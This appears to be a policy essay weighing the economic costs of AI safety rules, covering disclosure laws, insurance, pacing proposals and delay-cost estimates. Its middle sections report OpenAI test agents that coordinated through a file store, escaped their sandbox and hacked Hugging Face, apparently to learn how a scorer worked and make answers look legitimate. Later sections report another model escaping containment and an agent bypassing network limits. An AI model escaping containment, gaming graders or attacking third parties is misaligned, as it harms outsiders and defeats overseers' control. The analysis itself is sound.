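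Abiri has good evidence that leads in AI don't last. In rankings based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although America had about ten times as much computing infrastructure. The success of Kimi K3 in July 2026 fits this pattern. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains only a brief advantage by giving up safety rules.

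But this argument also supports Sacks's worry about delay. When rivals catch up quickly, deregulation is less useful as a national strategy, but any one company also loses more from a delay, because customers switch more readily when a rival is close behind.

Abiri also argues that well-designed rules needn't slow innovation, but his evidence is mixed. He presents a survey about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies, as early data on AI rules. In that survey, 57 percent of institutional investors called clear regulation the main driver of growth. He also cites IBM's report that common standards for recording the origin of data cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58 percent. But IBM adopted those standards voluntarily, and companies usually do that because they expect to benefit.

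Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which selected firms can test new products under supervision. Firms that took part raised 15 percent more funding. The sandbox gives firms help that their competitors don't get, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of rules that only add duties. Abiri credits California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles with helping to create Tesla. That requirement created demand for a new kind of car, so it is also a poor comparison for frontier safety rules, which mainly create demand for tests and audits.

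His most useful example is the US Food and Drug Administration, because it runs an approval system. After Congress let the agency charge companies fees and reformed its procedures, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Approval evidently gets faster when the regulator has enough staff and clear deadlines. But even 9.9 months would be a very long time in AI. In the earlier example of a developer with $500 million in revenue, that delay would cost about $82 million in sales, or 16 percent of revenue. The model might also be out of date by the time it reached customers.

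China's experience is also mixed. Abiri notes that China has required security assessments of public AI services since 2023, contrary to Sacks's assumption that approval rules would constrain American developers but not Chinese ones. Eleven companies got approval within a month of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. But Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months, which suggests that such rules can cause delays.

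Abiri acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive. By his account, the Dodd-Frank Act, which America passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. The cases in this section broadly support that conclusion, but not his stronger suggestion that the trade-off between safety and speed is largely an illusion.

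Direct measurements of the effects of AI rules would be better evidence than these comparisons, but they are scarce. *Artificial intelligence* (Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin, 2026), a review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, mostly describes theoretical work on the subject. In one model, gradual adoption of AI is better where its harms are uncertain or irreversible. In another, regulators would let developers release low-risk systems at once and require a restricted trial of the others. Such models can help clarify when a delay would be worthwhile, but they can't show how much any existing law has slowed innovation or reduced employment.

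### Do rules explain Europe's weaker AI industry?

Europe seems to be an obvious counterexample to Abiri's argument, because it has the strictest digital rules of any large Western economy and American companies dominate its AI market. Abiri replies by drawing on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that rules such as the GDPR impose real costs, especially on small firms, but attributes most of Europe's technology gap to other causes. European companies find it harder to raise money because capital markets are small and divided by country. Bankruptcy law punishes founders who fail, immigration rules keep out skilled workers, and employment law makes it hard to reorganise a company.

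The timing supports Bradford. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, long after American companies had taken the lead. Google bought DeepMind, then Europe's most promising AI laboratory, in 2014, four years before the GDPR took effect. Later rules can't have caused either event, although they may have made it harder for Europe to catch up.

A country can evidently have trouble keeping technology companies and investment without a strict AI law. Britain has postponed its own comprehensive AI bill, but in a survey that Abiri cites, 43 percent of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. The organisation behind the survey said companies and capital were leaving for America, and pointed to shortages of investment and skilled staff.

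Money alone doesn't explain the gap, however. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and only $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, yet Chinese developers came close to the frontier. China has a huge domestic market with one main written language and one national government, while a European start-up has to deal with many languages and legal systems. European industry also generally pays much more for electricity than American industry does, which makes data centres more expensive to run in Europe.

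These explanations are hard to separate, because Europe differs from America in all these ways at once. The GDPR may well account for part of the gap, since an economy with fewer digital start-ups has fewer chances of producing a large AI company. But repealing the AI Act would not give Europe cheaper electricity or a single capital market, so that alone would probably not close the gap.

### Do companies move away or withhold products?

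Companies often warn that they will leave if rules become too strict. OpenAI has told the British government that AI developers decide where to train models based partly on clear regulation, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI was lobbying for favourable rules at the time.

Companies often can't avoid a regulation by moving their headquarters. The GDPR applies to any company that processes the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, and the AI Act also covers foreign developers that offer models there. To avoid such a law, a company has to give up its customers in the EU, which is expensive because the market is so large. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but it still operates there.

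A company can withhold a product from a country more easily than it can relocate. In spring 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. They first reported that Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that get around such blocks. A later version of the study, with more programmers, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

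The Italian episode is now mainly of historical interest. Programmers had used ChatGPT for only four months when Italy blocked it. They rely far more on today's much stronger models, so losing access now would probably disrupt their work more. The block also removed a product people already used, whereas a frontier safety rule would more often delay a new model while the old one stayed available.

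California should eventually provide better evidence. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and there has been no exodus of the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, released new frontier models that year, and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The best-known delays, to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, came from the federal government, not SB 53.

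This is enough to reject the prediction that a disclosure law would quickly drive the industry out of the state. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because AI investment grew so fast in 2026 that the growth could easily have hidden a loss of a few percent. Aghion and colleagues could detect such an effect in France because they had data on thousands of firms on either side of a threshold. SB 53 covers only five to eight companies, so economists may never be able to measure its effect on innovation as precisely.

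## Can oversight make AI more valuable?

Huang's remark at the White House implies that a safety rule can bring in business as well as prevent harm, because safety earns trust. For that to happen, the rule has to reduce failures, people have to trust AI more as a result, they have to use it more, and the extra use has to raise output. A rule that falls short at any of these steps may still be worth having, but it won't raise output by increasing trust.

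The gain in use wouldn't need to be large. In the imaginary country from before, AI adds $100 billion a year and a safety law costs $1 billion in paperwork and audits. Suppose 70 percent of adults use AI and another 15 percent stay away because they distrust it. If new users added as much output as existing ones, the law would cover its cost if it led 0.7 percent of adults, or about one in 20 of the distrustful, to start using AI. If it also delayed products at a cost of $4 billion, nearly one in four of the distrustful would have to start. The required shares would probably be higher, since people who have avoided AI are unlikely to become its heaviest users.

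### Why developers spend too little on safety

A rule can also pay for itself by preventing damage that a developer would otherwise ignore. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance each year of an accident that does $100 million of damage, $80 million of it to outsiders. A monitoring system that costs $3 million a year would halve the chance. It would prevent an expected $5 million of damage a year, but the developer would bear only $1 million of that, so it has no financial reason to buy the system.

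That calculation changes if the accident would also drive away customers worth $60 million in profit. The monitoring then saves the developer $4 million a year, so it is worth buying even if no law requires it.

How customers react depends a lot on who gets hurt. Trout (2025) finds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces encourage care much more effectively when the victims are a company's own customers. A developer whose chatbot gives a bank's clients wrong advice may well lose the bank's contract, but a bank that is happy with its chatbot loses nothing when another of the developer's models, still in testing, breaks into somebody else's servers.

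### What the OpenAI incident cost

OpenAI's agents did that in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to hacking tests in which agents had to attack software and retrieve a hidden answer. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they turned an internal file store into a message board and found a way online through it.

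Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's request. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they found that the agents wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could make their answers look legitimately obtained. The agents already knew how to produce the answers, although early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal them. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible a week after the attack peaked.

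The damage was real but limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. They also took over an application run by a customer of another cloud company, Modal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff and outside specialists working around the clock to rebuild machines and replace passwords and keys. The company found no tampering with the public models and data that its users download, though it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. It also advised all its users to replace their access keys, which passed a little of the work on to them.

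Neither company has said how much this cost. For illustration, if 50 engineers spent four weeks on repairs at $200 an hour, the labour would cost $1.6 million. The $100 million figure in press reports is what Hugging Face demanded from OpenAI. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked for that much computing power so that its community could build cyber defences. OpenAI had not agreed by late July.

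OpenAI was itself affected, because it delayed training runs for its frontier models while it investigated. Better monitoring might have saved it time, which is one of the few concrete signs that safety can speed up development.

Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is a projection about a different event. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. The value of preventing such an attack depends almost entirely on how likely the attack is. Suppose it would do $300 billion of damage and a rule would halve its probability. The rule would be worth $1.5 billion a year if that probability were 1 percent a year, but $15 million a year if it were one in 10,000. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, so people can disagree about whether the same rule is worth its cost.

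### Would a rule have prevented it?

California's disclosure law was already in force in July and very probably covered OpenAI, but it did not stop the break-in. Publishing a safety framework therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will notice what its models are doing, though we can't tell from one failure how many others a law prevents.

An approval rule that applied only to releases would also have missed the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The rule would have had to cover internal testing. There were warnings to find. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was. They had the file store rebuilt, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed.

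To address this weakness, METR has proposed that companies log every case of an agent clearly defying its instructions and have the most serious ones investigated independently, according to The Decoder. The idea is promising because aviation regulators have learned a lot from similar systems, but no AI regulator has yet measured whether such a rule reduces accidents.

### Who pays for safety in a competitive market

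Most companies that use AI rent a frontier model from a provider and adapt it rather than train their own. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with one provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the same language model for customer service. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee for using the model, decides whether to pay for extra safety training, and competes for travellers.

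An agency's cost of serving one customer is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, which includes damage to the agency's reputation. The agency's own safety data is *k* and the provider's is *n*. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because the provider's general data suits the agency's work less well than the agency's own data does. The exponent *β* measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. If *β* is 1, doubling the total in brackets halves the cost of accidents.

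Competition gives each agency an extra reason to invest in safety training, because a safer chatbot lowers the agency's costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains nothing when a customer switches agencies, so a cartel maximising joint profit would spend less. With five agencies, fairly similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for about 53 percent more safety training than the cartel would choose.

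More competition can also reduce safety, however. Each agency in a crowded market sells less and so gains less from cutting its costs. Under the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five lowers the amount of safety training each aims for by about 17 percent. With five agencies, the level is also slightly below what would be best for the firms and their customers together.

The provider is more likely to spend too little. It earns a return on safety only by charging higher fees, and the agencies keep part of the benefit. If better training is worth $10 million to the agencies and the provider can collect half of that in fees, it won't spend more than $5 million. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates separately.

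### Audits, fines and subsidies

An audit that forces the provider to do more safety training may leave the final product no safer. Suppose the agencies want chatbots with 100 units of effective training. The provider supplies 40, so each agency adds 60. If an auditor makes the provider supply 70, each agency adds only 30 and the total is still 100. The audit makes the chatbots safer only if it pushes the provider above 100. A moderate requirement can still save money because the provider does the training once, instead of every agency doing it separately.

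Fines for accidents make everyone in the model spend more on safety. They also make AI less profitable to use, so some firms may adopt it later or not at all. Very strict audits have the same drawback and could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies for safety work raise both safety and profits, so they shouldn't discourage adoption, but the government has to pay for them. Tsoy suggests that it could tax the companies that benefit.

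In the model, moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes little, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. But adding new liability encourages safety if training can prevent the accidents.

The model supports a modest version of the claim that markets reward safety, but only for everyday errors that hurt the companies using AI. It leaves out catastrophes and assumes that auditors never make mistakes. It also leaves out third parties like Hugging Face, which suffer accidents without being anyone's customer. In the model, safer AI doesn't make travellers more willing to book, so it can't be used to test whether trust increases demand.

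### Does distrust keep people from using AI?

Americans are uneasy about AI. In a survey of 2,140 adults that the research centre AP-NORC carried out in late September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties' supporters said "too fast", including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

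*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most also gave high importance to growing the economy, and about half to promoting innovation. The public evidently wants both safety and growth, but these findings don't show that the two are compatible.

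The survey asked about the pace of AI and the government's priorities, not whether people trust the products they use. Someone can think AI is advancing too fast and still ask a chatbot for a recipe. The earlier survey found that 55 percent of Americans used generative AI. If that figure and the share who said AI was developing too fast applied to the same group of people, at least 19 percent of adults would be in both categories. The overlap is probably larger now, because the figure on use dates from August 2025.

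Distrust may affect what people use AI for more than whether they use it. Labow found that 21 percent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, while only 10 percent would use it to decide how to vote. The gap could reflect caution, but many voters had presumably made up their minds already. The same pattern might matter more in business. A hospital that lets AI draft letters but not change prescriptions gets only part of the benefit, and an independent audit might persuade it to allow more uses. This seems the most plausible way for oversight to raise output, but testing it requires evidence from hospitals and banks rather than opinion polls.

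Oversight could also reduce trust at first, because disclosure rules make more accidents public. That might be useful if people had been trusting AI too much. Safeguards can drive customers away as well. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own machines.

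Even if trust did lead people to use AI more, productivity might not rise, since national figures don't yet show a clear gain from the AI people already use.

### What aviation and nuclear power can show

Aviation is the most encouraging precedent. In the 1920s, American aviation companies asked for federal safety rules because crashes were scaring off passengers and investors. Regulators now have to approve every new airliner design before it can carry passengers. Yet the number of passengers carried by the world's airlines grew from about 300 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019, while flying became far safer.

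This shows that strict approval rules and rapid growth can coexist, but not that the rules caused the growth, because incomes also rose and better aircraft made flying cheaper. In 1978, Congress removed controls on American fares and routes, which increased competition, but kept the safety rules. A government can therefore deregulate prices and entry without giving up safety checks.

Aviation also shows that a company's fear of losing business is not always enough to keep its products safe. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion, and American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Before the crashes, the regulators had left much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. Karpf sees the same weakness in company-funded AI evaluators.

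Nuclear power is a warning about both accidents and rules. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused no confirmed deaths, but regulators responded with many new requirements. Companies had to redesign half-built reactors while paying interest on the money they had borrowed. This partly supports Cochrane's complaint about nuclear regulation. But construction costs were already rising before 1979, and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. It is therefore hard to say how much the rules, the accident and weak demand each contributed to the industry's decline.

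One operator's accident can also hurt all the others. Germany closed eight reactors within months of Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster, although none of them had failed. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry's reputation in the same way. If so, careful developers have a commercial interest in rules that bind careless ones.

Aviation and nuclear power differ partly in who suffers from an accident. Airline passengers risk their own lives and can refuse to fly, whereas a reactor endangers neighbours who may not buy its electricity. The attack on Hugging Face was closer to the nuclear case, so market pressure is less likely to prevent the next one. However, developers can change a model much more cheaply than a half-built reactor, so new AI rules needn't cause such expensive redesigns. Approval that took years, as it usually does for a new airliner, would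 be a more serious problem.

### Could insurance replace direct rules?

Insurance might make developers pay for risks to outsiders without a regulator deciding how each model is built. Suppose a developer must carry $10 billion of cover, and an insurer thinks the developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a loss that large. The premium will be at least $100 million a year. If better monitoring halves the risk, the developer saves about $50 million a year, so it has a reason to install the monitoring even if all the victims would be outsiders.

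Insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making the company pay part of each loss, inspecting its work and refusing to cover reckless behaviour. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. They don't always succeed. Insurers have set premiums too low in order to win customers, and some have encouraged companies to follow checklists rather than reduce risk, or to hide information.

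Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance could help most with large accidents that harm outsiders. A developer with $10 billion in assets that causes $300 billion of damage can lose only what it owns, so about 97 percent of the damage doesn't affect its calculations. Requiring insurance would make the developer pay in advance for more of that risk. But an insurer can run out of money too, and no payout could make up for a catastrophe that threatened humanity's survival.

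For any of this to work, the law must make developers liable for what their agents do, or they will have nothing to insure against. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI considers the case without merit. Insurers must also be able to inspect developers' safety work and estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened, which is very hard with so little data.

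Trout doubts that suitable insurance will appear by itself and recommends that governments require it. The requirement would focus on catastrophic losses and encourage a specialist insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. It would bar each developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. With only a few developers to cover, the market might support just one such insurer, which could make cover unaffordable for a new competitor or refuse it. Sacks's worry about regulatory capture would apply to that insurer as much as to a government agency, particularly if the established developers owned it.

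## What would it cost to slow frontier development?

Unlike disclosure rules and insurance, pacing limits how fast a developer can work, so its main drawback is that people wait longer for better models. The size of that loss depends on how much the delayed models would have added and whether developers can catch up afterwards.

### Amodei's September and November proposals

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access that its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support because some kinds of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

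Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study these dangers. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

In November he outlined a federal law. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and evaluators would work inside each company. The government could block a training run as well as a release.

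The most novel part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During that time, a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the abilities of the next one. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their own successors faster than people can follow. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The company could still sell the new model during the wait, so customers would notice the delay only when later models arrived.

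The law would also block models that pass certain capability levels without matching safeguards. In September Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. The technology analyst Michael Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that such a cap would reduce demand for chips directly, while capability thresholds would not. The thresholds therefore threaten data-centre construction jobs less than a cap would.

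Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and it has postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

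### Sacks's objections

Sacks replied to the September essay by telling the companies to go ahead and slow down, saying they could agree not to build superintelligence if they didn't want it. But he opposed the help they wanted from government. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he refused to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also argued for disciplining developers through product liability, which lets injured people sue, instead of an approval process. He told CBS News that he thinks the fears about AI are "becoming a panic".

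After the November essay, he returned to regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his complaint that the plan imposes fixed costs that large developers can absorb but that would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. He seems to have misread the proposal, which Parekh describes as applying only to companies at or near the frontier. Legislators could extend it to small models later, though, since some safety advocates also worry about those that anyone can download.

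The cartel objection is stronger. If competing developers agree to release better models more slowly, each can charge more for its old ones, so customers pay higher prices as well as waiting longer. If the law set a waiting period, the companies would at least not have to negotiate with one another. But Sacks's own advice has the same problem, because antitrust law may forbid rivals from agreeing not to build a product, and the companies might then need the waiver he refuses.

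In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants both liability and regulation and thinks neither is enough alone. He has the stronger argument on catastrophes, because a court can't collect more than a developer owns.

### Growth of 9 percent instead of 10

Amodei had earlier described the trade-off as growth of 9 percent a year instead of 10. He was answering John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, who asked in an August 2025 podcast interview whether the biggest risk was that regulation would slow AI down and deprive people of its benefits.

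An economy growing at 10 percent a year expands 2.59-fold in ten years. At 9 percent it expands 2.37-fold, so it ends up about 9 percent smaller and reaches the 2.59-fold mark about a year late. The lost output over the decade is worth roughly one year's GDP at the starting level. The slower economy is still far richer than one growing at the usual 2 percent, which would expand only 1.22-fold.

Put that way, giving up a point of growth for safety sounds like a small sacrifice. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei also gave a reason to think the economy could bear it. He suspects that powerful AI would make growth so fast that governments would find it harder to share the gains than to produce them.

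The comparison is less reassuring over longer periods or at lower growth rates. If growth stays a percentage point lower for 30 years, the economy falls more than three years behind and ends up 24 percent smaller. Losing a point also causes a longer delay when growth is slower. In the range that Moll and Imas expect, an economy that grows at 4 percent instead of 5 takes nearly two and a half extra years to reach the size it would have reached in ten.

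There is also no evidence that any particular safety policy would lower growth by one percentage point. The figure only illustrates a trade-off. A waiting period would delay models by a set number of weeks, which is different from permanently lowering the growth rate.

### The cost of a three-month delay

The cost of a delay can be estimated with a simple formula:

annual cost = length of delay × extra growth × GDP.

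The extra growth is the part that AI adds to the normal 2 percent. If AI makes the economy grow faster and all of that extra growth arrives three months late, output at any later date is what it would have been without a quarter of a year's extra growth. For the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, in which AI takes over much office work by 2030, this gives

0.25 × 0.134 × $44.4 trillion = $1.5 trillion a year.

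| Scenario for 2030 | GDP | Extra growth from AI | Cost of a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | about $34 trillion | 0.4 points | $34 billion a year |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 3.4 points | $0.3 trillion a year |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 13.4 points | $1.5 trillion a year |

With compounding, the extreme figure falls to about $1.35 trillion. Even the modest figure is about 5,000 times the highest estimate of what eight frontier developers would spend on safety reports.

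In the extreme scenario, the loss would fall mostly on people who own shares and other capital, since they receive nearly all of the gain. In the substantial scenario, workers would bear a little more of the loss.

A three-month wait for a model doesn't necessarily delay the whole economy by three months, however. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown. A 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer than the wait itself because each new generation of models would have to wait in turn. If Anthropic continued its 14-day version, it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks,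 respectively.

The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's researchers can keep working in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

If the extra growth in the extreme scenario were delayed as long as the white-collar milestone, the 60-to-90-day wait would cost $1.7 trillion to $2.5 trillion a year. By the same calculation, a delay of two to three days would cost $33 billion to $49 billion. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and he assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model. A company that had to wait only after large improvements would lose less time.

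Some critics think these measures are far too weak to be worth discussing as a cost. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day pledge to slowing a car from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, optimistically by his own account, that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

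### When lost time comes back

Suppose a developer releases a better model every six months, in January and July, and each one adds $100 billion a year to the country's output. If the January model is delayed until April but the July model arrives on time, the country loses $25 billion of output once. If every later model is also three months late, output is on average $50 billion a year lower for as long as the delays continue.

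A developer can sometimes catch up after a delay because researchers keep finding better methods and suppliers keep delivering chips. The next model may therefore be a larger improvement than the one originally planned. The company may also use the time for work it needed to do anyway. Anthropic says its delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Careful work might even save time overall if it prevented an accident that forced a longer stop. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up this hope as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The idea is plausible, but nobody has measured how many stops a slower pace would avoid.

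Catching up after a delay also depends on whether AI's contribution to growth has a limit. If hard-to-automate tasks eventually limit output, as Jones and Tonetti expect, a delayed economy reaches the same limit a few months later and the gap closes. If growth continues at a high rate, the delayed economy stays behind, and the gap in dollars grows every year.

Even if the economy catches up completely, people don't get back what they would have consumed in the meantime. Chips also lose value as newer ones come onto the market, and customers who switched to a competitor may not return.

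### How much could existing models do?

One argument for pacing is that most of the economic gain will come from using released models. People and firms still do very little of their work with AI, so they could keep raising productivity with the current models for years while developers slowed down. Slok's finding that ordinary companies can manage without the newest model supports this argument.

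The scenarios can be used to test this. Suppose that models in 2030 are only as capable as in the modest scenario, but people use them as often as in the other two. The productivity formula then gives these results:

| How often people use AI | Gain with modest models | Gain with that scenario's own models |
|---|---|---|
| As in the substantial scenario | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| As in the extreme scenario | 2.2% | 14.4% |

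Wider use of weaker models therefore delivers 44 percent of the gain in the substantial scenario but only 15 percent in the extreme one. Slowing the frontier costs much less than the headline figures if AI is moderately useful, but if AI is transformative, most of the gain comes from models that don't exist yet.

Even these shares may be too high, because people use AI more when it gets better. If software makes mistakes on five invoices in every 100 and nobody knows which five, a clerk still has to check them all and the company saves little time. If the next version gets only one in 10,000 wrong, the company may stop checking. Programming has already gone through such a change. Amodei points out that by mid-2026 models wrote most of the code at major AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line. Those companies could not have done this with the old models,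 however diligently they applied them.

If most gains come from using AI, badly designed rules on how hospitals and banks use it could cost more than rules on a few developers. In 2022 the British government preferred to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). Amodei takes nearly the opposite position. He wants binding rules for frontier models, but for AI's applications in fields such as medicine and energy, he worries more that regulators will hold up progress than that they will miss serious risks.

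### Delayed medicines

The most serious argument against delay is that it would postpone medical treatments. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If, for illustration, treatments found by future models would prevent 1 million deaths a year, getting them three months late would result in 250,000 deaths that later growth couldn't make up for.

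A delay of a few months can matter even though drugs typically take seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory process. A drug that enters the process three months late will also come out three months late, unless something else is holding it up.

Trials or approval may well hold up a new drug even if AI helps discover it sooner. Amodei expects AI to produce so many promising drugs that regulators won't be able to cope without reform. If drugs are already waiting for trials or approval, discovering another one three months sooner may save nobody, while shortening the queue would save many people. A government that slowed frontier development and sped up drug approval could leave people better off overall, though faster approval would be worth having even without the slowdown.

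The harm to drug research also depends on the type of rule. Under a waiting period, researchers could use a new model immediately, and their only loss would be that its successors arrived later. If the government could block releases, researchers might not get the new model at all. The government could reduce that harm by letting selected laboratories use the model under supervision, if the danger came from public release and not from the model itself.

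### What OpenAI's pauses reveal

OpenAI slowed its own work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in August, after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment. On 20 September, an agent assigned to retrieve information got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its latest models. The company said in November that this pause lasted until 1 October.

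According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026), the September pause affected only internal development, and ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept running. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one with more safeguards. In late September it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

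A developer can evidently stop frontier training for 11 days without cutting off its customers. The pause may even have had a small commercial benefit, because OpenAI could have used the idle training chips to serve more people through its paid services, though it has not said whether it did. Earlier in September it had been so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

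We can't infer from the pauses what a longer, compulsory slowdown would cost. OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and we don't know when its next models would otherwise have appeared. The abandoned training run was expensive, but poor containment caused that loss, and a slower pace might have avoided it. OpenAI also had less reason than usual to fear that competitors would race ahead, because the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace only days before (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A pause with no clear end could also frighten investors, and a fall in AI investment would do damage that an 11-day pause did not.

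Anthropic's share price adds a little evidence. On the day the company announced its delay and the 14-day wait, its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading, having dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before. Investors clearly didn't treat six weeks as a disaster. But other news also affects a single morning's share price, and some investors may have been pleased by the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors too.

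Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, but the voluntary wait he has adopted for his own company is 14 days. He calls it an experiment and may extend it. The Straits Times still reads the difference as a sign of commercial pressure. We would expect this gap if slowing down alone costs a company much more than slowing down together with its competitors.

### China and the cost of slowing down alone

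Anthropic has said that a pause by one laboratory would change "who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. An American law would deal with that problem among American developers but would not bind Chinese ones, so its cost depends partly on how far behind the Chinese developers are.

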